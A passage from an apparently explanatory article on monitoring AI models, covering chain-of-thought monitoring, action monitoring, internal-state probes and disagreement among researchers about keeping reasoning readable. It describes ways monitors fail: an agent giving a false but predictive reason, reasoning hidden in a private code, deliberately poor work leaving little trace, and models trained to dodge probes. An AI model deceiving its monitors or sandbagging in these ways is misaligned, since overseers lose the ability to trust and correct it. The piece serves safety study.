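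These results are promising, but an informative chain can still mislead. If the invoice agent writes "The supplier prefers instalments, so I'll pay 480 four times", a reader can predict its payments perfectly, so the chain would get the highest score even though its reason is false. Mutual information doesn't require plain English, so in principle a private code could score well if whatever calculates the reward could decode it. The models in the experiment had been made hard to monitor on purpose, so it is uncertain whether the method would work on a model like Astra, whose decline has no agreed cause.

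### Watching actions and internal states

A monitor doesn't have to depend on the chain of thought. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of actions, outputs and any other available evidence. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes considerable computing power.

Some misconduct, such as deliberately poor work, can still leave little evidence in an agent's actions. UK AISI nevertheless considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. However, it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

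A model's internal states could provide evidence that the model has not put into words. According to *Loss of Oversight*, developers have begun to use simple probes of these states in some products, while more advanced techniques remain experimental and are not ready for most safety-critical uses. Developers must train a probe on examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, so it may miss new kinds of misconduct. If they trained models to avoid triggering the probe, they could run into the same problem as when they penalise chains of thought.

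Researchers at the AI companies disagree about how much effort to spend on keeping chains readable. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the approach too fragile to be the basis for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a useful method is worth keeping until something can replace it. One OpenAI employee predicted that monitors of internal states would match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed this could happen, but only because the chains might have lost almost all their value by then.
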